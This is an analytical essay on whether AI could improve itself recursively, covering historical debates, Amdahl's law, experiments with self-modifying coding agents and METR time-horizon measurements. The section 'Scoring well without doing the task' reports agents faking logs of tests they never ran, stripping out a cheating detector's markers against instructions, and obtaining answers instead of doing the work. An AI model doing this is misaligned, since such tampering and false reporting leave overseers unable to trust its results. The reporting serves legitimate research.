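Chollet's point about environments is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky's main counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go from scratch in three days and surpassed all human knowledge of the game. He saw no strong reason why an AI couldn't do the same with scientific reasoning. But Szabo had already given a reason in 2011: a computer can simulate Go perfectly but most of the world only badly. Go is close to the ideal case for learning by simulation, so AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence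 about research where experiments are slow and their results ambiguous.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a lone AI would need to match the combined brainpower of civilisation. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people coordinating online, led by four chess masters. People combine their abilities inefficiently, partly because they can communicate only through speech and writing. An AI might therefore overtake a large group of humans more easily than one would expect from their numbers. But the example also gives some reason to doubt that a collection of narrow AI systems would be as capable as the sum of its parts.

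### Drexler's loop of services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler thought a collection of specialised systems could improve itself without general intelligence. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from an observation much like Szabo's, that AI mostly comes as separate services such as translation and image recognition. AI research also consists of loosely connected tasks, including developing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that is good at everything. If AI can gradually take over all human tasks, it can take over these too, and each one it takes over speeds up the research.

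In his model, a development service improves each system, and no system rewrites itself. The service gathers data from many running copies of a system, builds a new version, tests it and releases it. The released version can be fixed software that cannot learn. On this view, the whole collection of services has general intelligence, because together they can develop new services when someone needs them.

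By 2017 researchers had automated parts of this process with software that searched for better training settings, training rules and network designs. People still had to decide what the software should search through, and Drexler expected that choice to depend on human insight for some time.

Szabo had concluded that there would be no runaway growth, because computers can simulate so little of the real world. Drexler instead called the automation of AI research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. He thought the belief that an explosion needs a self-rewriting agent had made people complacent.

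Two specialised systems could improve each other in a loop even if neither could do the other's job. Suppose a company has one system that designs chips and another that searches for better training methods. Faster chips let the second system run more experiments, and the company uses the methods it finds to retrain the chip designer. Suppose also that a 1% better chip designer makes chips 0.8% faster, that 1% faster chips lead to 0.9% better training methods, and that 1% better methods make the chip designer 1.5% better. Multiplying 0.8, 0.9 and 1.5 gives 1.08, so a 1% improvement in the chip designer leads to a further 1.08% improvement, and the process sustains itself.

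If better methods improved the chip designer by only 1.2%, the product would be 0.86. An initial gain of 1% would then grow to about 7% in total before levelling off. If people searched for the training methods at a steady pace that faster chips didn't affect, faster chips would not improve the chip designer. Specialisation therefore prevents a cascade only if the systems leave out some necessary work or help one another too little.

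Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* collects several objections to Drexler. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that in deep learning, one system trained to do a whole job tends to beat a chain of separately designed parts. He expected services to come first and a single agent to outperform them later. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubted that complex tasks always divide neatly, and thought that combining the parts to do something new would require a broad understanding of the world.

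Hanson defended Drexler with evidence from economics. Economists have studied at length why firms make some things and buy others, and making something in-house tends to be worthwhile when its production needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions. He also thought people often underestimate how much internal structure large software systems need.

Ngo's objection is the harder one for Drexler to answer. Even when a team of engineers designs an airliner, somebody has to understand all the parts well enough to make them fit together. In a loop made only of narrow systems, people would probably have to do that work, which could become the slowest part of the loop.

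### Amdahl's law and the work that remains

The computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out in the 1960s how much the slow part of a job limits the whole. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days. If AI does 80 days' worth of the work instantly and perfectly, the other 20 days remain, so the project goes five times as fast. If AI does 95 days' worth, five days remain, and the project goes twenty times as fast.

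Errors reduce these figures if people have to check the AI's work. In the last column of the table, checking is assumed to take a tenth of the time people used to spend doing the work.

| Share of work automated | Speed-up with no checking | Speed-up with human checking |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 times | 3.6 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 6.9 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 100% | no limit | 10 times |

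AI's reliability matters more as it takes over more of the research. Checking its work removes less than a third of the speed-up when AI does 80% of the research, but more than nine tenths when it does 99%.

In a March 2026 piece in Interconnects, Lambert applied Amdahl's law to researchers who direct AI agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but he doubted that many could come up with 300 or 400 tasks a day. He expects models that direct other models to run into the same problem soon. Even ten thousand agents would tend to have the same ideas if their underlying models were similar. Progress would therefore still depend on the intuition of a few top researchers and on the time experiments take.

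This is one source of friction in what he calls "lossy self-improvement". He thinks AI is already automating engineering and will later automate routine model research, such as choosing settings and running minor experiments. He is much less confident that it will find new paradigms, such as models that keep learning after training. He also estimates that over 90% of the challenge in post-training, the later stage of training that makes a model useful, lies in the last 1–3% of performance.

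Lambert's forecast depends on whether the share of research that AI can't do stays the same or shrinks. If it stays at 20%, research can go up to five times as fast as before. If it halves every year, that limit doubles every year, reaching 40 times after three years, and research could keep accelerating even though AI never does all of it. Lambert himself describes AI moving from writing low-level code to deciding on architectures. His doubts about new paradigms are a reason to expect this movement to slow down, but not to expect it to stop at any particular point.

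The human share of coding has shrunk quickly. *What does “recursive self-improvement” mean for the technology?* puts Claude's share of Anthropic's code in the "low single-digits" before Claude Code came out in February 2025, and at over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

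Suppose coding takes half of research time and then becomes eight times as fast. By Amdahl's law, research as a whole would go only 1.8 times as fast. Coding would then take up 11% of the remaining time, and making it instantaneous would speed up research by only another 12.5%. Further acceleration would have to come mostly from other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

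However, Amdahl's law assumes that people don't rearrange the work when part of it gets faster. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that AI progress might speed up by a factor of 50 if researchers thought a thousand times faster, but by at most a factor of five if computers ran a thousand times faster. By Amdahl's law, the first guess means that thinking takes up about 98% of research time. If the gain from faster computers were close to five, computing would have to take up about 80%, and the two shares can't add up to more than 100% unless thinking and computing overlap.

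The guesses make more sense if researchers change how they work. Yudkowsky expected sped-up researchers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner, and a company short of good ideas could use extra compute to try more mediocre ones. A limit calculated from how researchers spend their time today may therefore be too low.

### How the predictions turned out

By late 2026 the strongest AI systems were general-purpose models, contrary to what Szabo expected. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model set records on a range of mathematics and science tests and can inspect data in professional software. It also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

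Protein design is a harder test for general models, because companies have built specialised models for this kind of work. SecureBio, which tests AI systems for biological risks, found that the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol excelled at running protein-design workflows (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). But running a workflow can involve using specialised tools, so this doesn't show that a general model could do without them.

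The line between specialised and general systems is also less clear than Szabo assumed. OpenAI built GPT-4b micro, a specialised protein model, from a scaled-down version of the general-purpose GPT-4o, according to a passage quoted in the online discussion *Accelerating life sciences research*. GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model that OpenAI announced in April 2026, scored 75.1% on a test of biological data analysis, slightly ahead of the general-purpose GPT-5.4 at 73.2%.

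General models can also make specialised tools. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools. This resembles the service Drexler described for developing new services, except that a single general model provides much of it. Such a model could also do some of the coordination that Ngo thought narrow systems would struggle with.

Szabo and Hanson both misjudged how machines would acquire knowledge. Szabo wrote in 2011 that stores of information like Wikipedia were nearly meaningless to a computer. Hanson defended Cyc, Lenat's project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, and expected AI to be able to use its database well before it could use ordinary writing. Language models learned from ordinary writing.

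Hanson was closer than Yudkowsky to the truth about the importance of knowledge. Lenat had concluded from his work on Eurisko that AI systems learned slowly because they knew too little, and Hanson found this plausible. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need less data than a human does. Language models became capable by learning from far more text than any person could read. This fits Lenat's diagnosis better than Yudkowsky's expectation, though Yudkowsky could fairly reply that language models aren't well-designed minds.

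Neither side of the 2008 debate described today's AI industry very well. A forum post, *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, quotes Hanson's later observation that machine-learning systems were fairly close to one another in ability and improving gradually. That doesn't look like a single project getting far ahead of the others. But Lambert thinks two or three companies are forming an oligopoly, which would be far more concentrated than improvement spread across thousands of firms. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* attributes this concentration to the high fixed cost of training a leading general model, which only a few companies can afford.

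### Which parts of the fragility claim survive

Hall described an older dilemma in which general methods were too weak for any problem of real size. That no longer holds, because current models are both broad and capable. But their breadth doesn't make them reliable, particularly when their work is hard to check.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But the division they describe is close to the one Szabo drew between what a computer can simulate and what it can't. Szabo was wrong to expect that machines would have to be narrow, but he predicted fairly well where they would be strong.

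The gap between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks can grow while both improve, if performance on verifiable tasks improves faster. A growing gap therefore doesn't show that AI is stuck on open-ended work. Critics of the cascade would need to show that open-ended performance is improving too slowly to keep up with the rest of the loop. The research group Epoch AI's hand-graded test of real work is more relevant to that question than a benchmark with a fixed answer key.

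AI research includes both kinds of task. Anyone can time a new version of a numerical routine and see within minutes whether it is faster. A new training method may take days or weeks to test, and Lambert points out that a model that is more accurate on paper isn't always more useful to the people who use it. Choosing a research direction is harder still, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right. An AI system could rapidly improve every part it can test and still waste much of the gain by working on the wrong problem.

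Drexler's system of services is also more fragile if the services derive from the same model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* predicts that most important AI systems will be modified versions of a few general models, and warns that problems in a general model could carry over to every system built from it. A company's separate systems for writing code, running experiments and reviewing the results could then share the same blind spots, which would make the reviews unreliable.

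## Experiments with systems that modify their own code or training

Since 2025, several research groups have built small versions of the cascade and run them for dozens of rounds. In most of them, a coding agent rewrites its own scaffold while the language model inside it stays the same. The experiments are far smaller than an AI company's loop, but they replace some of the invented numbers in the argument about errors with measured ones.

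### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system that starts as a deliberately simple coding agent. It consists of a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first contains only the starting agent.
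2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the logs of a coding task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten tasks from a coding benchmark. If it can no longer edit code, the system discards it.
5. Otherwise the child joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. It then attempts 50 more tasks, and the most promising agents attempt 200 in all.

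The system can go back to an earlier version after a bad change, because every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent. An agent's chance rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it has. Under the formula that Zhang and colleagues used, an agent that solves 20% of the tasks and has no children is about as likely to be picked as one that solves 50% and has nine.

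After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real problems in open-source Python projects, up from 20% for the starting agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system had learned to view files line by line and to replace a short passage instead of a whole file. It had also begun to make several attempts at a task and have another model choose the best one.

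On SWE-bench, only 51.3% of the agents the system generated could still edit code, so about 39 of the 80 redesigns broke the agent. If each version had built on the last without testing, and the failures were independent, ten redesigns in a row would have worked about once in 800 attempts. An unchecked chain would have ended almost immediately, as the critics' formula predicts, but with testing, the system more than doubled its score.

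Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

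The last row is the best experimental support I know of for the claim that errors compound. The system in that row had no archive. It still discarded agents that couldn't edit code, but it kept changes that made an agent worse without removing that ability, and every later agent inherited them. After eighty rounds, its score had risen three points on one benchmark and not at all on the other.

Always modifying the best agent did better, but scored about ten points lower than the full system on SWE-bench. The full system's best agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, and a rule of keeping only improvements would have rejected both. A change that lowers the score at first can lead to later improvements, so a stricter acceptance test isn't always better.

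The row in which the starting agent makes every change shows how much of the progress depended on recursion. Even though the agent making the changes never improved, it produced agents that scored 39% on SWE-bench, a gain of 19 percentage points. Letting improved agents make the changes added another 11 points, bringing the full system's gain to 30. The gains with the fixed agent also tapered off early.

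Improved agents also broke fewer of the new agents they designed. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change. This is some evidence that successful redesigns can lower the error rate. However, the figure was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, where agents could still redesign themselves, so self-modification seems to have reduced errors only when the system could keep its good designers.

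Some of the gain carried over to other benchmarks and models. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent's gain on SWE-bench was smaller, from 20.0% to 24.5%. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved scaffold scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the original scaffold scored 19.0%. The newer model did no better than the old one in the original scaffold, which suggests that the scaffold's crude tools were the main obstacle and that part of the rise came from fixing an obvious weakness.

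The results on Polyglot are less impressive. Two Claude models each gained little more than one percentage point from the scaffold that had evolved there with a different model. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but gains that small hardly support that claim. The score also rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 sampled tasks but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. Such a drop is expected when a system picks the best of dozens of agents on a small test, because the winner's score is partly due to luck.

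One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer one would have kept improving.

### Successors that waste fewer changes

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several later systems. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the system picks parents. It pools the results of each agent's whole family, because an agent's own score is an imperfect guide to how good its descendants will be.

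Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solved 30 of 100, while agent B solved 4 of 10 and its descendants solved 60 of 100. A has the higher score of its own, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine favours B because it pools each agent's results with those of its descendants, which gives A 36 successes in 110 attempts and B 64. The pooled score is a better guide to an agent's value in a cascade, which depends on producing good successors.

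In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce mistakes in diagnosing why an agent failed. The Darwin Gödel Machine bases each change on one agent's failure on one task, which could have many causes. Their system can also compare an agent's attempts at several tasks, or two agents from different families on the same task.

A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why this helps. Suppose a scaffold has 100 components, one of which is faulty, and each task needs ten of them. After one failure, any of the ten could be faulty, so a designer that picks one at random has a 10% chance of finding the fault. After two failures on different tasks, the fault must be among the components that both tasks need. On average there are fewer than two of these, so the chance rises above 50%. Without becoming any more capable, the designer makes fewer changes to working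 components and so has fewer chances to break them.

With this method, the model Qwen3.6-35B rose from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot, although only its scaffold changed. This is a much larger gain than the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved on the same benchmark. Polyglot can now measure little further improvement, because even a far better successor could gain only another 6.7 points. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but that score doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have had a different starting score.

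### Automated research loops

In other experiments, an agent does a piece of AI research. In autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits the script that trains a small language model. After each edit, the program trains the model for five minutes, then keeps the edit if one validation score improves and restores the old script if it doesn't. According to the essay *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the agent tried about 700 edits and the program kept 20. Together, those 20 edits cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by 11%.

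The test therefore rejected about 97% of the proposals. Many of these may have made no difference, so the share of harmful changes may be lower. The successful changes had small effects, each saving about 0.6% of the training time if they contributed equally.

Some of the 20 may have been flukes. With about 680 useless proposals, a false-accept rate of 1% would let through about seven, a third of the number kept. But the improvements held on a model with twice as many layers, so most of them probably weren't flukes.

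Autoresearch could tolerate this failure rate because each failure took only five minutes. The 700 training runs add up to about 58 hours. If every trial took a week, running them one after another would take more than 13 years. A company can run many trials at once, but each then needs its own compute. The harm from a high error rate therefore depends heavily on how long it takes to detect a failed change.

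Autoresearch also isn't a full cascade, because the agent that edits the script doesn't get any better.

Agents do worse when they have to build a whole system. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, AI systems had a day to build a working agent from scratch. Only 5 of 39 configurations beat a simple baseline written by a human engineer, and the same prompt could produce a working agent on one run and a broken one on the next. In PostTrainBench, agents carried out the later stages of training a language model by themselves. On average they fell well short of the human-made version, but they beat human experts on one subtask with an objective score. Critics point to the same divide between checkable and open-ended work in AI research generally.

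### Scoring well without doing the task

Some agents in these two benchmarks raised their scores by obtaining the answers or a finished model instead of doing the work. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that stronger models did this more often and in subtler ways. If so, the acceptance test must catch more frequent and subtler cheating as the designers improve, and a false-accept rate measured on a weak agent is a poor guide to the rate for a strong one.

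*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, which helped build the system, describes how one error by the agent led to another. The agent sometimes wrote a log showing that tests it had never run had all passed. It later read the log and concluded that its code had passed the tests.

Zhang and colleagues tried to use the system to fix this fault. They wrote a detector for invented tool use, scored each agent on how rarely it triggered the detector, and ran the loop for 150 rounds. One agent reduced the problem somewhat and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored 2 after two changes by removing the markers that the detector relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. A loop that selected agents by this score would have ranked the second agent higher.

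The researchers noticed the cheating because the archive records every change and people read the code. They also found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see how the detector worked, but hiding the detector's code didn't prevent the perfect score in this experiment.

Most of these systems keep their test fixed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) instead lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents they grade. The standard can change only between stages of the search. The resulting agents beat a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine on two coding benchmarks. The method also improved the writing of papers and proofs, where a fixed benchmark can't grade the work directly.

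An evolving test can keep up with agents that have learned to exploit the old one, but it can also drift away from what people wanted. Keeping the standard constant within each stage makes that stage's scores comparable, but doesn't guarantee that the next standard will be better. On coding tasks, the researchers could check the results against known right answers, which a loop working on open-ended research would often lack.

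### Training on a model's own output

Changing a model's weights carries another risk, known as model collapse. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported training a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then training each later version on text the previous one had written. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

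In the same year, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a tiny share of machine-made data can cause collapse, according to Zhang and colleagues, who compared language models with von Neumann's self-reproducing machines. In that result, "collapse" means only that adding more training data stops improving the model, so performance plateaus but doesn't necessarily decline with each generation.

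Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, showed that error builds up much more slowly when each generation's data is added to the old data than when it replaces it. They analysed linear regression, a simple statistical model, with each generation learning from data labelled by its predecessors. If new data replaces the old, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten generations as after one. If all the data is kept, the second generation adds at most a quarter as much error as the first, the third a ninth, and so on. The total is at most 1.55 times the first generation's error after ten generations, and it stays below 1.65 times however long the process continues. They found the same pattern in language models they trained.

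Model collapse is therefore a serious problem for a loop that discards its original data and accepts whatever the model writes. An AI company has no reason to do either, since it can keep its human-written text and add machine-written text only after checking it. Keeping the old data limits the damage, but any improvement has to come from new information, such as test results.

Jiang and colleagues trained a customer-service model on its own failures, and their results show that the training method also matters. They tried three ways of training the model on a small batch of corrected mistakes. Ordinary fine-tuning broke down during training. A method that trains on preferences between answers taught the model to hand customers over to a human immediately, and the model passed only 15.1% of simulated cases.

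In the chosen method, one copy of the model sees an explanation of the mistake and teaches another copy that doesn't. The model trained this way passed 94.1%. All three methods started from corrections that had already been checked, so checking the data accurately didn't protect the system from a bad training method. Testing each finished model separately did protect it, by exposing the two failures before either version could replace the one in service.

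### Why gains level off

Many self-improvement loops stop improving after a few rounds. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, September 2026) offers a general explanation, the "stationarity dichotomy". A system's gains must shrink towards zero if the set of changes it can reach stays fixed, and can continue at a steady rate only if that set keeps growing.

The first half follows from arithmetic. Suppose an agent solves 40% of a set of tasks, and no change it can make would take it above 90%. Its future gains can't total more than 50 percentage points, so at most ten rounds can gain five points or more. For the second half, suppose every round gains at least some fixed amount. However small that amount is, quality will eventually pass any given level, so there can't be a fixed ceiling.

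Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that rewriting the scaffold alone can enlarge the set of changes an agent can reach, even though its model stays frozen. For example, an agent might write a script that runs one test in isolation, then use it in later rounds to check repairs it couldn't check before. The researchers assume that the frozen model still limits how capable the agent can ultimately become, but the agent could improve a great deal before reaching that limit. Many people assume that a system can't become much more capable unless someone retrains it, and safety reviews that check only whether a company has retrained its model would miss such improvements.

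Their own data fit the theory but don't test it. They gave coding agents four rounds to fix each of 55 software problems, and the gains from further rounds shrank towards zero. They also examined 401 real sessions of AI-assisted programming, in which the amount of code changed fell steadily from one saved version to the next. But 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed show the same pattern, so the decline may only mean that any programming job eventually runs out of things to fix. They propose but haven't run the decisive experiment, which would keep the model fixed, add new capabilities to the scaffold one at a time, and check whether the gains return.

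SIA, a system described in *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, can change both its scaffold and its model's weights. On a legal classification task, its score stalled at 50% when it changed only the scaffold, and rose to 70% when it also trained the weights. This gives some indirect support to the idea that a frozen model limits how much scaffold changes can achieve. But SIA was scored on the same tasks it was optimising for, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

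The dichotomy is hard to apply because nobody can measure the set of reachable changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine writes Python, which can express any program, so in principle it could reach every possible scaffold from the first round. The theory is useful only if "reachable" means what the model could find in practice, and then it is hard to tell whether the set has grown until the gains appear.

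No benchmark score can pass 100%, so gains on a fixed benchmark must eventually shrink, even if the system's underlying ability keeps growing. A curve that flattens near 100% is therefore weak evidence for the error-rate objection, while one that flattens far lower is much stronger evidence. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, levelled off at 23% when it ran without its archive.

Unlimited improvement does not strictly require a steady gain from each round either, because, as Ord pointed out, shrinking gains can still add up without limit. But such progress would be too slow for an intelligence explosion unless the rounds also became much faster. The dichotomy does not settle whether real systems can keep extending their own capabilities.

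### Whether the gains compound

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could rewrite their own code but not the procedure for deciding what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts both into a single program that the system can edit, so an agent can become better at coding and also change how it looks for its next improvement. The tests and the rule for choosing parent agents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

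The new system did about as well at coding as the original Darwin Gödel Machine, but better at other kinds of work. Over 80 rounds, its score on the full Polyglot coding benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. In 100 rounds, its accuracy at predicting which research papers a conference had accepted rose from 0% to 71% on papers it hadn't seen. The original stayed at 0% in its median run because its fixed procedure for suggesting improvements was meant for coding. The starting agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the rise to 71% overstates the improvement.

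In one run, the system's 64th version judged 61% of papers correctly. A later change went too far, and version 66 accepted 94% of all papers and judged only 52% correctly. The agent wrote in its notes that the change had "over-corrected" and, to fix this, drew up stricter rules for rejecting papers. The system had developed this kind of record-keeping by itself, and the records let later versions learn from a failure instead of inheriting it.

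Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the system had become better at improving things in general. They took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and gave them the new task of writing a program that grades solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They kept the designer fixed and allowed it 50 rounds. The original designer made no progress in the median run, while the evolved designers produced graders that agreed with human experts 63% of the time. Nearly all of this advantage came from the part of the program that proposes changes, so some of what the agents had learned about improving programs carried over to an unfamiliar task.

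This is the best evidence so far that a system can get better at improving, but a longer experiment makes it look less like the start of an intelligence explosion. When the designers could also keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, those that started with the earlier experience reached 64.0% and those that started from scratch reached 61.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experience helped early on, but if improvement compounded strongly, the gap should have widened rather than nearly closed. Part of the reason may be that further gains become harder as scores rise, but Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

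Liu and colleagues, who reviewed self-improving systems more widely, make the same distinction. An agent that performs better at its task isn't necessarily better at producing the next improvement, so a rising score doesn't prove that a loop is recursive. Chen and colleagues caution that this research is new. In their survey, 74% of the papers appeared in 2026, so other groups have had little time to repeat the results.

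So far, the experiments show that a system can improve itself for dozens of rounds even when half or more of its changes fail, provided it tests them and can return to earlier versions. They don't show that the improvement compounds. Most of them leave the underlying model unchanged, measure progress with one narrow score and stop within a few hundred rounds. A stronger test would have versions of the system from, say, rounds 10, 100 and 1,000 each improve the same starting agent on the same budget, then compare the gains on tasks that none of them has seen.

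## How often AI systems fail on long tasks

People who call general-purpose systems too error-prone are usually thinking of longer tasks than the small edits in those experiments. The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, which estimates a time horizon for each AI agent. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If new models failed about as often as old ones, the horizon would hardly grow.

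### How METR measures a time horizon

The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which every fix reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

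METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates instead.

Each agent attempts every task six times. After checking for runs in which the agent cheated, METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

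chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

A 16-hour task is one that takes a person 16 hours. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person. The human times are for someone new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. A person who knew the code well would need less time.

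### From one hour to a working week

METR's first results, in March 2025, showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. It has grown faster since then:

| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
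| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version, tested in March) | May 2026 | 16 hours or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), released on 20 November 2026, reports on a suite with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the GPT-6 Astra figure and puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is a tenfold rise each year. Failure rates on well-specified technical tasks have therefore fallen quickly with each generation, the opposite of what the fragility claim requires.

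The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more, according to METR (2026). None took longer than 30 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

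ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried several ways of allowing for errors in the human timings. None changed the estimated doubling time by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 16-hour horizon might really be as short as 7 hours or as long as 37. At the recent pace, agents' horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so even an error that large would make little difference to the overall trend.

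Equal steps on METR's scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the early growth was easy, but recent models are well past that range.

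### A constant chance of failure

An agent that can do an eight-hour task might seem able to do a 16-hour one, by doing one eight-hour task after another. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple reason why it often can't. Suppose the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

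2^(−t/h)

and h, the 50% horizon, is the agent's half-life. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is LeCun's formula for text generation, applied to minutes of work instead of tokens.

An agent's half-life, h, is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Its horizon for any other success rate p is h × ln p / ln 0.5, which is 0.322 times the half-life for 80% success and about a seventieth of it for 99%. An agent with a 16-hour half-life would therefore succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes.

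Ord's curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The critics' argument against the cascade depends on much the same assumptions.

People in METR's tests did better than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded on about half of the tasks at the 1.5-hour mark. A constant failure rate would then imply 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes. He also noted that the human results combine people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

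### Failure rates that fall

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task:

2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If the shape parameter κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every AI model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Larger models failed less often overall, but their κ was no lower.

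Ord accepted the result within weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord explains that a curve with an extra parameter always fits better, so the fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, but every model's κ was significantly below 1. He puts the typical value at about 0.6. For the same 50% horizon, agents do better on long tasks than his half-life model predicted and worse on short ones:

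| Agent with a 16-hour horizon | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (κ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 99% success | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Longest task at 80% success | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 18% | 27% |
| Success on a 160-hour task | 0.1% | 3% |

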